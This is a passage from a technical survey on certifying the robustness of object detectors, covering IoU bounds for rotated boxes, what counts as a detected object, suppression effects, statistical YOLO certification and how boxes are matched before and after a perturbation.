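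Brückner and colleagues simplified the task. Every image contains a single object, and the detector reports only its highest-scoring box, so non-maximum suppression is not needed. They randomly drew 50 images per dataset from those that the model handled correctly. In the SSD and YOLOv3 models, they replaced the max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values, with layers that take the average, because a verifier can represent an average exactly. The SSD model has 11.3 million parameters and the YOLOv3 models have 8.7 million; all three detect runways. The YOLOv2 model is a reduced version from the 2023 verification competition and works on everyday photographs.

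The table gives the number of images certified out of 50:

| Model (image size in pixels) | Brightness 0.1 | Brightness 0.3 | Brightness 0.5 | Contrast 0.1 | Contrast 0.3 | Contrast 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD (128 × 128) | 40 | 9 | 0 | 42 | 30 | 14 |
| YOLOv2 | 47 | 28 | 4 | 50 | 48 | 36 |
| YOLOv3 (64 × 64) | 50 | 50 | 47 | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| YOLOv3 (128 × 128) | 50 | 42 | 40 | 50 | 43 | 40 |

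The verifier showed that the model fails in nearly all the remaining cases, and it ran out of time on only three, all for SSD at brightness 0.5. These results therefore reflect the models' robustness more than the limits of the method. The verifier also certified the YOLOv3 models against motion blur on at least 43 of 50 images, even at the strongest setting. A single number controls how each of these perturbations changes the whole image, so the perturbation set is much simpler than one with independent noise on every pixel.

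Replacing max-pooling with average pooling made the smaller YOLOv3 model much easier to verify and left its accuracy about the same. At brightness 0.3, the verifier certified only 15 of 50 images for the original max-pooling model and ran out of time on 33. It certified all 50 for the average-pooling model, but those certificates do not apply to the original.

The tighter IoU limits mattered much less. Averaged over all the boxes the SSD model proposed, they were less than half as wide as those from the method of Cohen and colleagues. Yet when Brückner and colleagues put the older method into the same verifier, the two methods' total running times differed by no more than about 5% on both SSD and YOLOv2. At brightness 0.1, for example, verifying the SSD model took an average of 731 seconds per image with the new limits and 739 with the old.

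They explain this as a trade-off, because tighter limits avoid some splits but take longer to compute. Splitting also reduces the need for tighter limits. As the parts of the problem get smaller, so do the intervals, and even a loose formula becomes accurate enough. If a prover computes its intervals once and never splits them, any looseness in the IoU formula remains in the certificate.

For 3D boxes with a known heading, the same reasoning applies to a third direction and gives 13³ = 2,197 candidates, still few enough for a computer to check easily. But if the heading can vary, the argument fails because the length, width and position of the footprint no longer separate into independent directions.

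### A lower bound for boxes that can turn

Huang and colleagues derived a bound for this case. Its inputs are an interval for each of the seven box parameters and a fixed true box of length l, width w, height h and centre height z. In the steps below, the subscripts min and max mark the ends of an interval.

1. Separate the shared volume from the volume covered together. For a given centre and heading, making a box larger can only increase both volumes. The IoU is therefore at least the smallest shared volume of a box with the minimum dimensions, divided by the largest combined volume of a box with the maximum dimensions.

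2. Find the smallest shared height. Two vertical spans of heights h and h_min, with centres at z and z′, share the smallest of h, h_min and (h + h_min)/2 − |z′ − z|, or nothing if that is negative. Let h₁ be the lowest value over all permitted z′. For a car of known height whose centre can move by 0.10 m, h₁ is 1.5 m. Doing the same with h_max gives h₂.

3. Find the smallest shared footprint. The shared area equals the predicted footprint's area minus the part that lies outside the true footprint. To limit that part, compute how far each of the four corners can move along each ground axis. This gives a small rectangle of possible positions for each corner. The convex hull of the four rectangles, which is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them, contains every possible footprint. Let A₁ be the area of this hull outside the true footprint when the box has its minimum length and width,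 and A₂ the same area for the maximum length and width.

4. Find the largest combined volume. It is at most the volume of the true box plus that of the largest predicted box, minus the smallest volume those two can share.

Together these steps give:

IoU ≥ h₁(l_min·w_min − A₁) / [l·w·h + l_max·w_max·h_max − h₂(l_max·w_max − A₂)]

The bound is valid, but it can be very loose. Suppose everything about the example car is exact except its heading, which can be off by up to 10° either way. A corner then reaches at most 2 cos 10° + 0.9 sin 10° = 2.13 m from the centre along the car's length, and 0.9 cos 10° + 2 sin 10° = 1.23 m across it. The hull is a rectangle of 4.25 by 2.47 m, with an area of 10.49 m². Of this, 3.29 m² lies outside the true footprint. The heights cancel, and the formula gives:

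(7.2 − 3.29) / (7.2 + 7.2 − 3.91) = 3.91/10.49 = 0.37

The true minimum is 0.81. Most of the gap comes from overestimating how much of the box lies outside the true footprint. Replacing the hull with smaller regions shows where the overestimate arises:

| Region | Area outside the true footprint (m²) | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hull of the four corner rectangles (the published formula) | 3.29 | 0.37 |
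| Hull of the positions that corners can really reach | 2.92 | 0.42 |
| All ground that the box covers at some heading within 10° | 1.66 | 0.62 |
| The box at a single heading of 10° | 0.74 | 0.81 |

The corner rectangles combine each corner's farthest reach along the car with its farthest reach across it, although the corner reaches one limit when the box turns left and the other when it turns right. Correcting this mistake alone raises the bound by only 0.05. The hull lowers the bound more, because it includes space between neighbouring corners that the box doesn't cover at any heading. A gap remains because even the exact region combines left and right turns, while any one box has a single heading.

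The same kind of loss affects the other parameters. For the shift of up to 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10 m in either direction, the formula gives 0.45 instead of 0.66. For a size error of up to 5%, it gives 0.75 instead of 0.86, because step 1 divides the shared volume of the smallest box by the combined volume of the largest.

At the IoU threshold of 0.5 that Huang and colleagues mainly use, the formula can certify the example car only if the predicted heading stays within about 7° of the true heading, even if the rest of the box is exact. The true IoU stays above 0.5 until the heading error reaches about 40°. Some of the difference between their certified and test results may therefore come from the formula rather than the detectors or the smoothing.

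One can tighten the bound by cutting the heading interval into 20 slices of 1°, applying the formula to each slice, and keeping the lowest result. Within a slice, the corners hardly move, so the hull fits closely around the box. For the example car, this raises the bound from 0.37 to at least 0.77. The extra calculation involves only geometry, so the detector does not have to run again. The position and size intervals could also be sliced, but the number of combinations then grows quickly.

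Slicing doesn't help if the heading interval contains values that the detector never outputs. A heading that always stays within 5° of either 0° or 180° guarantees an IoU of 0.90. But a single arc that covers both directions also includes sideways headings, so no valid bound based on that arc alone can exceed 0.29. The prover would have to keep two separate arcs.

### Overlap with the clean box and with the true box

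All these methods work with any fixed reference box. Even a certificate around the clean box gives some information about accuracy if one knows how well that box fits the real object.

The link is that 1 − IoU behaves like a distance. Mathematicians call it the Jaccard distance, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third box is never shorter than the direct way. For a perturbed box P, the clean box C and the true box T, this gives:

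IoU(P, T) ≥ IoU(P, C) + IoU(C, T) − 1

The proof is short. Write |A| for the volume of a box A, and D(A, B) for the volume that lies in exactly one of A and B. Then:

1 − IoU(A, B) = 2D(A, B) / (|A| + |B| + D(A, B))

Any point that lies in only one of P and T must also separate C from one of them, so D(P, T) ≤ D(P, C) + D(C, T). The fraction grows with D, so replacing D(P, T) by this sum gives an upper limit:

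1 − IoU(P, T) ≤ [2D(P, C) + 2D(C, T)] / (|P| + |T| + D(P, C) + D(C, T))

We can split the right-hand side into two fractions. Since |T| + D(C, T) is at least |C|, the first fraction is at most 1 − IoU(P, C). By the same argument, the second is at most 1 − IoU(C, T). The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the boxes, so the inequality also holds when they have different headings.

Suppose a certificate guarantees an IoU of at least 0.85 with the clean box, and the clean box has an IoU of 0.85 with the true one. Every perturbed box then has an IoU of at least 0.85 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.70 with the true box, which just meets KITTI's threshold for cars. This bound can't be improved without further information. For example, suppose the clean box is 4.0 m long, the true box covers only its front 3.4 m, and a perturbed box covers only its rear 3.4 m. The true and perturbed boxes each have an IoU of 0.85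 with the clean box, but they share only 2.8 m of the 4.0 m they cover together, so their IoU is exactly 0.70.

The inequality also works in the other direction:

IoU(P, T) ≤ 1 − IoU(P, C) + IoU(C, T)

If the clean box of the example car is 1 m too far to the side, its IoU with the true box is 0.8/2.8, or 0.29. A certificate of 0.85 around that clean box proves that no perturbed box has an IoU above 0.44 with the true box. A higher certificate lowers this limit, which makes it stronger proof that the detector is wrong under every perturbation in the set.

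For an annotated scan, there is little reason to use the inequality, because the prover can compare the parameter intervals directly with the true box. If it finds the exact minimum IoU, the result is at least as good. The inequality is more useful for scans without annotations. Tests on similar annotated scans show how often the clean box reaches a given IoU with the true box. Combining that rate with the certificates gives a statistical estimate of how often perturbed boxes stay accurate, even if each certificate is absolute.

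### From a required overlap to a tolerance

Engineers sometimes need to solve the reverse problem, finding how much error they can permit for a required IoU. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) face this problem in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, when they move a trained network onto an aircraft's computer. The aircraft's hardware rounds numbers differently, so the outputs differ slightly from those the developers tested. Valot and Fabre's team therefore ask how large a difference ε in the box coordinates is acceptable if the detector must keep a required average precision.

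Their method has two steps. First, they work out the lowest IoU that a box can have if its corner coordinates change by up to ε. Let the true 2D box measure x by y and the tested prediction x₁ by y₁. If the prediction is too small in both directions, the worst case makes it smaller still:

IoU_min = (x₁ − ε)(y₁ − ε) / (xy)

Similar formulas cover predictions that are too large, or too large in one direction and too small in the other. The second step is to recompute the average precision with these worst-case values for a series of ε, store the results in a table, and read off the largest ε that still meets the requirement. The paper proposes this method for object detectors but does not try it on one. Its two experiments are on networks that estimate a helicopter's weight and the loads on an aircraft.

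The formulas fit boxes that share one corner with the true box, so that only the opposite corner moves. Suppose a detector predicts the car's footprint exactly, and the IoU must stay at or above 0.7. With one corner fixed, solving (4.0 − ε)(1.8 − ε) = 0.7 × 7.2 gives a tolerance of 0.40 m. If both corners can move, as in an ordinary detector, each dimension can shrink by 2ε, and the tolerance is only 0.20 m. Using the one-corner formula for such a detector would therefore permit twice the safe error.

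In 3D, a box of the right size and heading reaches an IoU of t only if the fraction p of its volume that it shares with the true box is at least 2t/(1 + t). For the car at t = 0.7, this minimum is 82%, which allows an error of about 13 cm in each of the three directions at once. For the pedestrian at t = 0.5, it is 67%, which allows about 11 cm.

These tolerances use up the entire permitted loss, so they leave no room for errors in size or heading. If a box's position and size were exact, its heading could be off by almost 19° before the IoU fell to 0.7. Different sets of tolerances can therefore meet the same required IoU. Whoever writes the specification has to either divide the permitted loss among position, size and heading, or certify the IoU directly without learning which kind of error occurred.

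## What does it mean that an object is still detected?

An existence guarantee is a proof that the detector still reports the object under every perturbation in a given set. Researchers define "reports the object" in several ways, and the weaker definitions can count an object as reported when anyone watching the road would say the detector missed it.

### From some box to exactly one box

Let N(x′) be the detector's final list for an altered scan x′, after the confidence threshold and non-maximum suppression, and let T be the true box of the car ahead. From weakest to strongest, a guarantee can require this for every x′:

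| N(x′) contains | A failure this permits |
|---|---|
| some box | The car's box disappears, but the pedestrian's box remains. |
| some box labelled "car" | The car's box disappears, but a parked car 40 m further on keeps its box. |
| some box labelled "car" whose IoU with T is at least t | The detector reports the car twice. |
| exactly one such box | The detector also reports a car on an empty stretch of road. |

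Guarantees that don't specify a location can be enough when the scene contains a single object, such as a runway. In traffic, they guarantee almost nothing about a particular car. ObjectSeeker, a 2022 defence against printed patches that hide objects from 2D image detectors, provides a slightly stronger guarantee that some box covers part of the object. A box around the rear metre of the example car could meet that guarantee with an IoU of only 0.25.

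Requiring a minimum IoU ensures that the box overlaps the object, but still allows duplicates. Suppose the detector returns two boxes of the car's exact size, one 1.2 m too far forward and the other 1.2 m too far back. Each has an IoU of 2.8/5.2 = 0.54 with the true box, but their IoU with each other is only 1.6/6.4 = 0.25. If non-maximum suppression deletes boxes only at an IoU of 0.45 or more, it keeps both, and together they cover 6.4 m of road.

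With a high enough threshold t, such duplicates become impossible. By the triangle inequality for 1 − IoU, two boxes that each have an IoU of at least t with the true box have an IoU of at least 2t − 1 with each other. Write η for the overlap at which suppression deletes the lower-scoring of two boxes of the same class. At most one good box can then survive if:

t ≥ (1 + η)/2

For η = 0.45 this requires t = 0.725, so KITTI's threshold of 0.7 for cars is slightly too low. A detector with stricter suppression, at η = 0.1, needs only t = 0.55.

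None of these guarantees mentions the heading. A box that faces backwards passes all four.

### Invented objects

A car that brakes hard for an object that isn't there can cause a collision too. To rule out such false detections, a specification must require every box on the list to have the right class and an IoU of at least t with some true box. An empty list satisfies this condition, so the condition is useful only together with an existence guarantee.

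Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, define three kinds of attack on a 2D detector. Robustness against each is a separate specification:

- **Misdetection.** There are at least as many detections as true objects, and every true box has an IoU above t with some detection, whatever its class.
- **Misclassification.** The same holds, and the overlapping detection also has the right class.
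- **Overdetection.** There are no more detections than true objects, and every detection has the right class and an IoU above t with some true box.

A pedestrian whom the detector labels as a car therefore counts as misclassified but not as missed.

Robustness against both misclassification and overdetection is close to a complete guarantee. It requires the number of detections to equal the number of objects. If the threshold t is at least 0.5, no detection can count for two objects that don't overlap, because it would have to share more than half of its volume with each. Every object therefore gets exactly one box, with none left over. This argument suits 3D boxes better than 2D ones, because real cars don't occupy the same space, but their 2D boxes overlap whenever one car partly hides another. At a threshold of 0.3, which the ONCE benchmark uses for pedestrians, a single box around two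 people walking side by side could count for both unless the matching is one-to-one.

Elboher and colleagues prove these properties only for networks that always output exactly one box for an image with exactly one object. In that setting overdetection and misdetection coincide, since a misplaced box both misses the real object and reports one that isn't there. The proof rules out extra boxes only trivially, because the network cannot produce them. None of the deterministic certificates discussed so far rules out invented objects for a detector that can output a varying number of boxes.

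### Proving it for a single box

To check the IoU condition with an existing verifier, Elboher and colleagues avoid the division in the formula. For a positive union, an IoU above t means the same as:

shared area − t × combined area > 0

They add layers to the end of the network that compute the left-hand side, and α,β-CROWN, a leading verification tool, then checks whether that value can drop to zero or below. They verify the class in a separate run, which is valid because there is only one box. In a longer list, one box might have the right class and another the right position, so separate proofs would not show that any single box has both.

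They trained three small networks, which find handwritten digits, runways and traffic signs. On 680 test cases with digits, the general verifier proved 183, found counterexamples for 240 and left 257 undecided. The best version of the method by Cohen and colleagues, which does not search for counterexamples, proved 240 of them and left the other 440 undecided. The general verifier settled more cases but proved fewer, and it took 2.7 seconds per case, while the method by Cohen and colleagues took about 0.01.

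The choice of t greatly affects the results. With pixel noise of up to 0.0001 on traffic signs, raising t from 0.5 to 0.6 and then 0.7 cut the number of proofs from 100 to 84 and then 55. With noise of up to 0.01, the same increases raised the number of counterexamples from 4 to 28 and then 58. The network's mean IoU on unaltered test images is only 0.73, so many images probably fail at 0.7 before any noise is added.

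### How a worse box can remove a good one

When a detector proposes many candidate boxes, a proof about one of them can fail to protect the object, because suppression may delete that box. Take two candidates for the example car:

| Candidate | Position error | IoU with the true box | Certified score range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 m forward | 0.82 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| B | 1.5 m forward | 0.45 | 0.60 to 0.90 |

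The detector can miss the car even though candidate A has a good box and a score that stays well above a threshold of 0.8. Some perturbation may give A a score of 0.87 and B a score of 0.90. The two boxes have an IoU of 0.57 with each other, so suppression keeps B and deletes A. The only box left is B's, which has an IoU of 0.45 with the ground truth, so the car no longer counts as detected at t = 0.5.

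This problem doesn't arise for the weaker guarantees. Suppression deletes a box only in favour of a higher-scoring one of the same class, so the highest-scoring candidate of each class always survives. If some candidate labelled "car" stays above the confidence threshold, a box labelled "car" will reach the final list, but it may be the wrong box or surround the wrong car. Certified detection rates such as those of Huang and colleagues need a certified lower limit on the confidence score, but that limit alone doesn't establish where the surviving box is.

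### The competition's detection benchmark

The annual competition for verification tools includes a simplified detector from the YOLO family of 2D image detectors. The network divides a 52 × 52 pixel image into 13 × 13 cells and proposes five boxes in each, for a total of 845. The property to verify is that at least one of these boxes still predicts the same object with a high enough score. It applies to the network's raw output, before suppression, and its published description sets no minimum IoU. A proof of the property therefore doesn't rule out the kind of loss that candidate A suffered.

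For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list 72 instances of this benchmark with a total time limit of six hours, an average of five minutes each. They place it in the regular track, which includes benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for. A year earlier, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* listed it in the extended track. Seven of the 13 tools in 2026 entered every regular benchmark. α,β-CROWN won overall in both years, although the ranking depends mostly on other tasks. Brückner and colleagues report more specific results for the competition's 2023 YOLO network, on the stricter IoU property.

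The benchmark's property is modest partly because the first version of VNN-LIB could not express an IoU condition directly, a limit that Alberti and colleagues criticised. That version also could not apply the same network twice within one property, as Ladner and colleagues note. A property requiring that an object reported in one altered frame is still reported in the next would have to apply the network to both frames.

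Even a simple "at least one box" requirement is awkward to write. A competition specification describes the counterexample as a list of alternative cases, each a set of conditions that must all hold. The counterexample to "at least one candidate passes" is "every candidate fails". If passing depends only on the score, one case is enough, in which all the scores are below the threshold. If the class must also be right, each candidate can fail in at least two ways, and the specification needs a case for every combination. Ten candidates require at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, and 845 candidates require at least 2⁸⁴⁵, which is too many to write out.

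The usual solution is to move the property into the network, as Elboher and colleagues do with the IoU. Extra layers could compute the smallest margin by which each candidate meets its conditions, then take the largest of these values over all candidates. The specification then needs only one inequality, which requires the result to be positive. In version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, an author can also write the IoU condition directly. Suppression remains cumbersome because it compares pairs of boxes, and 845 candidates form more than 350,000 pairs.

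Rounding also matters when a guarantee depends on a score threshold. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another. Since 2026, a counterexample whose output meets the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns full points, but it no longer counts as evidence against a tool that proved the property.

### A statistical guarantee for a full detector

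Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, include suppression and work with full-sized YOLO models. They say an object disappears if no box on the final list has both the right class and an IoU of at least t with the true box. A deterministic proof is out of reach at this scale. For images of 640 by 640 pixels, even basic methods for bounding the network's outputs may need more than 5,000 GB of memory. They therefore sample random noise and ask how often the object disappears, in three steps:

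1. **Bound the outputs.** Run the detector on 30,000 noisy copies of the image and record the largest change in each output number. This gives every output an interval around its clean value. Then draw 5,000 new copies and scale all the intervals by one common factor, the smallest that makes them contain the new outputs too.
2. **Check suppression.** Search all combinations of outputs within these intervals for one that leaves no good box on the final list. If there is none, the object is safe.
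3. **Refine.** If the search finds a failure, estimate from samples how far it lies from any output that the detector really produces. If the distance is at most 0.01, report the object as unsafe. Otherwise, remove a ball of that radius from the search region and repeat step 2.

In Step 2, a candidate protects the object if it always has the right class, a high enough score and a good IoU with the true box, and if every box that could delete it also has a good IoU. In the example above, A does not protect the car because B can score higher. The search takes 4.9 seconds per object on average because most candidates can never interfere and are excluded beforehand.

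Step 3 is needed because separate intervals allow combinations that never occur. If the scores of A and B always rise and fall together, B may never overtake A even if their intervals overlap. The refinement raised the certified IoU by 0.08 to 0.17 on average, depending on the model and noise level.

The statistical argument depends on the common factor in step 1. Because the second round of sampling fits only one number, the number of samples it needs does not grow with the number of outputs. Let α be the permitted probability that noise takes an output outside the intervals, and β the permitted probability that the random draws were misleading. The second round then needs at least this many samples:

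(2/α)(ln(1/β) + ln(2/α)) + 2

For α = β = 0.0099 this is about 2,000, and Liu and colleagues use 5,000. One refinement adds a similar error to both probabilities and takes 2,000 more samples. In total, 37,000 samples per object guarantee with 98% confidence that random noise makes the object disappear at most 2% of the time.

The paper compares this with more than 11 million samples for an older sampling method and more than 100 million for another, but the 11 million figure comes from bounding 25,200 candidate boxes separately. Testing the final list directly takes far fewer samples than any of these methods. If the detector still finds the object in all of 194 random copies, one can also state with 98% confidence that the failure rate is at most 2%, because 0.98¹⁹⁴ is just under 0.02. The longer method adds a region of possible outputs. Before refinement, one can use this region to check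 further properties of the same image, even ones chosen afterwards, without new samples.

### What the guarantee covers

Liu and colleagues tested eight YOLO models on 100 everyday photographs with 527 objects. The noise changed each pixel value by up to one or two levels out of 255. To judge the results, they drew a million noisy copies and called an object stable if it never disappeared. The table shows three of the models at t = 0.5:

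| Model | Noise (levels) | Stable objects | Stable objects verified | Unstable objects wrongly verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 1 | 374 | 95.7% | 1.3% |
| YOLOv3 | 2 | 365 | 85.8% | 0.0% |
| YOLOv8x | 1 | 385 | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| YOLOv8x | 2 | 370 | 89.7% | 0.6% |
| YOLO11x | 1 | 390 | 94.9% | 2.9% |
| YOLO11x | 2 | 379 | 85.2% | 1.4% |

The few wrongly verified objects do not contradict the guarantee, which permits a failure rate of up to 2%. The million-copy test is much stricter than the guarantee. If none of the copies fail, the failure rate is below about three in a million at 95% confidence.

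The method also computes a lower bound on each object's IoU. For each candidate, it finds the lowest IoU with the true box that the candidate, or any rival able to delete it, can have. The object's bound is the highest of these values. Liu and colleagues compare the bounds with the results of an attack that uses the network's gradients to search for the most harmful noise. At t = 0.5, the average difference in IoU is 0.42 to 0.53 across the models and noise levels. For the older sampling method, with a million samples, it is 0.47 to 0.62.

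They present the smaller difference as a sign of tighter bounds, but its size shows that many of the bounds do not hold for every input. A bound that did could never lie above the result of an attack. For YOLO11x at the lower noise level, the method verifies about 70% of all objects at an IoU of 0.5 or more, and the average difference is 0.49. If those bounds lay below the attack results, the attacked boxes would have to be nearly perfect, so many of the bounds must lie well above the IoU that the attack leaves. Deliberately chosen noise can make the detector fail even where random noise of the same size almost never does.

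Brückner and colleagues object that these certificates are unsound, meaning that the method can approve a perturbation set that contains a counterexample. The objection is correct if the claim is about every input, but Liu and colleagues make a weaker claim, a probabilistic guarantee for a stated distribution of noise. They say they are concerned with sensor noise, not attacks, and they stress that the guarantee applies to the original detector, whereas smoothing certifies a modified one. Their result is therefore an estimate of how often ordinary noise hides an object rather than a certificate.

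The same approach can address invented objects with a change only to step 2. The new check requires every box that might reach the final list to have an IoU of at least t with some true box. It allows duplicates and ignores class, which Liu and colleagues treat as a separate property. They tried it with YOLO11x on ten images under three types of noise. It verified 92.31% of the stable cases for uniform and Gaussian noise, 86% for isolated faulty pixels, and none of the unstable cases. The sample is tiny, since 12 out of 13 gives 92.31%.

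These results are all for 2D boxes. The sampling in steps 1 and 3 only requires running the detector, so it should also work for LiDAR detectors with a fixed number of candidates. Step 2 would be harder because the solver would need bounds on the IoU of boxes that can rotate, both with the true box and with one another.

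## How are the boxes found before and after a perturbation paired?

A statement such as "box 3 moves by at most 0.2 m" is meaningful only if a rule identifies which box in the altered scan's list corresponds to box 3. Position in a list sorted by confidence score is unreliable for this. Two boxes swap positions in the list when their scores change order, even if neither box has moved in space, and when one box drops below the score threshold, every later box shifts up one position.

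In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) built a 2D image detector in which most layers limit how fast the output can change with the input. They tested it against attacks but did not certify its robustness, and they list matching by IoU among the reasons such guarantees are hard to obtain for detectors.

For example, a second pedestrian of the same size could be at y = −2.1 m, walking 0.9 m ahead of the pedestrian at y = −3.0 m in the same direction. Each box is 0.8 m long, so the boxes are 0.1 m apart.

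### A specification for whole lists

Let N(x) be the clean list and N(x′) the list for an altered scan. Write b ~ b′ if two boxes have the same class and agree within the chosen tolerance, which can be a minimum IoU or a set of parameter bounds. A specification for the whole list then has two halves:

- **No lost boxes:** for every x′ in S(x) and every b in N(x), there is a b′ in N(x′) with b ~ b′.
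- **No invented boxes:** for every x′ in S(x) and every b′ in N(x′), there is a b in N(x) with b ~ b′.

Because "there is" comes after "for every x′", the partner of a clean box can come from a different part of the network's output for each perturbation. If the order of the quantifiers were reversed, one fixed position in the output would have to hold the right box for every x′, which is much harder to achieve.

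Engineers already use formulas of this kind to monitor perception systems. *PerceMon* (2021) describes a logic that can quantify over the objects in a video frame and refer to their classes and confidence scores. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) presents a similar logic that also covers 3D boxes. A monitor checks whether a formula holds on a given stream of data, whereas a certificate states that it holds for every x′ in S(x).

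The two halves together don't guarantee that the lists are equally long. At a threshold of 0.3, a single box 1.7 m long around both pedestrians counts as the partner of each, with an IoU of 0.8/1.7 = 0.47. Duplicate boxes can also pass, so a one-to-one pairing is needed to rule out both errors.

### Rules that choose a partner

Benchmarks usually pair boxes by greedy matching. *Hermes' Seal* (Hasan, Vassilev and colleagues, 2026) writes out the version from the COCO image benchmark, which goes through the detections from the highest score to the lowest. A detection can be matched to a true box that is still unmatched if the class is right, the score is high enough and the IoU reaches a threshold. The paper builds this rule into a cryptographic proof that a car's detector meets accuracy targets on a set of test images. To keep the proof small, the car sorts the detections beforehand and the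 proof only checks their order.

Optimal assignment gives every possible pair a cost and uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost. DETR, a family of image detectors, uses this method during training to assign predictions to true objects. *Detection Transformer with Stable Matching* (2023) gives the usual cost as the sum of three terms, based on class, coordinate differences and overlap.

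Either method can use the distance between centres instead of IoU, as nuScenes does.

*Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) pairs the 3D boxes detected before and after a scan is corrupted, matching them within each class. It then measures how much their scores and bird's-eye overlap have changed. Unmatched boxes are counted separately, relative to the longer of the two lists for each class. If the clean list holds one car and one pedestrian and the corrupted list holds only the car, half the boxes are unmatched. The resulting score measures sensitivity to individual corruptions and gives no guarantee for a whole perturbation set.

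### Where the rules jump

Greedy matching can make a tiny movement appear large. The two pedestrians' clean boxes are at 0 and 0.90 m along the line on which they walk. If a perturbation moves both boxes forward by about 0.4 m and the rear box has the higher score, greedy matching pairs the rear box first, with the nearest clean box.

| Perturbed boxes | Distances under greedy matching | Distances under optimal assignment |
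|---|---|---|
| 0.44 m and 1.30 m | 0.44 m and 0.40 m | 0.44 m and 0.40 m |
| 0.46 m and 1.30 m | 0.44 m and 1.30 m | 0.46 m and 0.40 m |

In the second row, the rear box has just passed the midpoint at 0.45 m, so it is paired with the front pedestrian's clean box. The other perturbed box is then paired with the remaining clean box, 1.30 m away. A movement of 2 cm has nearly tripled the largest reported displacement. A tiny change in score can cause the same jump, because if the front box had the higher score, it would be paired first and each box would again be paired with its own pedestrian's clean box.

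For lists of fixed length, the total cost of the optimal assignment has no such jumps, because it is the minimum over a finite number of pairings, and the cost of each changes continuously as the boxes move. The pairing itself can still jump where two pairings have equal cost. *DN-DETR* (2022) attributes unstable training in DETR to these jumps, in which a small change in the cost table can change the matching enormously. *When Does Inexact Matching Ensure Balance and Inference without Adjustment?* (2026), a statistics paper, proves a limit on the change when every member of the smaller group gets a partner from the larger one. Changing one member of either group can give many others new partners, but the set of chosen partners changes by at most one member.

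Jumps make a proof harder because a prover handles a whole set of outputs at once. If the set contains outputs on both sides of a jump, the prover has to allow for both pairings, and the interval for "the box paired with the rear pedestrian" has to cover both people. Checking every pairing separately soon becomes impractical, since two lists of ten boxes can be paired in 10! = 3,628,800 ways.

A prover can often avoid this work. The optimal cost is never higher than the cost of any particular pairing, so one convenient pairing is enough to prove an upper bound. Similarly, the set-level specification requires only that a suitable partner exists, so the proof can use any such partner. This approach doesn't work for greedy matching, which may select a worse pairing than the one in the proof.

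Matching also caused a gap in a statistical guarantee. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) uses annotated images to choose a confidence threshold and a margin to add to each predicted 2D box, to try to keep the average error on new images below a set level. For localisation, it pairs each true box with the prediction that needs the smallest extra margin to cover it, and several true boxes may share one prediction.

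Their proof assumes that lowering the confidence threshold never increases the error, since it only adds boxes. But a new box can be the closest match by the chosen distance and still have a larger error than the box it replaces. For example, if the distance combines position and class, a box with a better class score can replace one with a better position. Andéol and colleagues restore the guarantee by replacing the error with an upper bound that never increases as the threshold falls, which makes the margins larger.

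### Distances between whole lists

A specification can limit the distance between the two lists instead of judging each pair separately. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any box in either list to the nearest box in the other. Keeping this distance below a tolerance is equivalent to requiring both halves of the set-level specification, so it has the same weakness. Rahmathullah, García-Fernández and Svensson (2016) note in *Generalized optimal sub-pattern assignment metric* that the Hausdorff distance is insensitive to differences in the number of objects.

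Their own distance, GOSPA, comes from research on tracking several targets by radar and similar sensors. It charges for every missed or extra object:

GOSPA(X, Y) = min [ Σ d(x, y)^p + (c^p / 2) · u ]^(1/p)

The minimum is over all one-to-one pairings, which may leave objects out. The sum is over the pairs, d is the distance within a pair, and u is the total number of unpaired objects in the two lists. A larger exponent p gives more weight to large errors. The cut-off c is the distance beyond which pairing two objects adds more to the total than leaving both unpaired.

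The older OSPA distance pairs as many objects as possible, with each distance capped at c. It adds c^p for each extra object in the longer list, then averages over the number of objects in that list. The table compares the two for a clean list with one car and one pedestrian, using distances between centres, p = 1 and c = 2 m.

| Perturbed list | OSPA | GOSPA |
|---|---|---|
| Car shifted by 0.3 m, pedestrian unchanged | 0.15 m | 0.3 m |
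| Car shifted by 0.3 m, pedestrian missing | 1.15 m | 1.3 m |
| Car shifted by 0.3 m, pedestrian missing, false pedestrian 10 m from both | 1.15 m | 2.3 m |

The false pedestrian in the last row doesn't change OSPA. If the clean list is empty, OSPA equals c whether the detector reports one false object or ten. Rahmathullah and colleagues therefore removed the averaging and set the penalty for an unpaired object at c^p/2, so one missed and one false object together add as much to the total as a pair at the cut-off distance.

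The specification would require the GOSPA distance between N(x) and N(x′) to be at most r for every x′ in S(x). With the values above, any r below 1 m rules out missing and extra boxes and limits the sum of the centre shifts to r. With a larger r, the specification treats a lost pedestrian as no worse than a one-metre error in the position of a car. GOSPA still jumps when a box crosses the confidence threshold, as must any distance that adds a fixed penalty for a missing box, because the list of boxes itself changes abruptly.

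### Above an IoU of 0.5, the pairs are unique

Under one condition, no assignment algorithm is needed. Let A and B be two clean boxes that do not overlap, and let P be any perturbed box. The volume that P and A cover together is at least the volume of P, and the same is true of P and B, so:

IoU(P, A) + IoU(P, B) ≤ |P ∩ A| / |P| + |P ∩ B| / |P| ≤ 1

The last step holds because the parts of P inside A and inside B don't overlap, so their volumes add up to at most |P|. The two IoUs therefore cannot both exceed 0.5, and P can match at most one of the clean boxes. The IoU required for a match must be strictly above 0.5, because if two boxes of equal size touch, a box that exactly covers both has an IoU of 0.5 with each.

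*Panoptic Segmentation* (Kirillov, He and colleagues, 2018) proves this for image segments, which are sets of pixels. Neither the true nor the predicted segments can overlap in that task, so uniqueness holds in both directions, and greedy and optimal matching give identical pairs. For a detector, only one direction is automatic, because two overlapping perturbed boxes might both match the same clean box. To get a one-to-one pairing, it is enough to prove that every clean box has a match above 0.5 and that the perturbed list is no longer than the clean one. The matches are then all different, and no perturbed box is left over.

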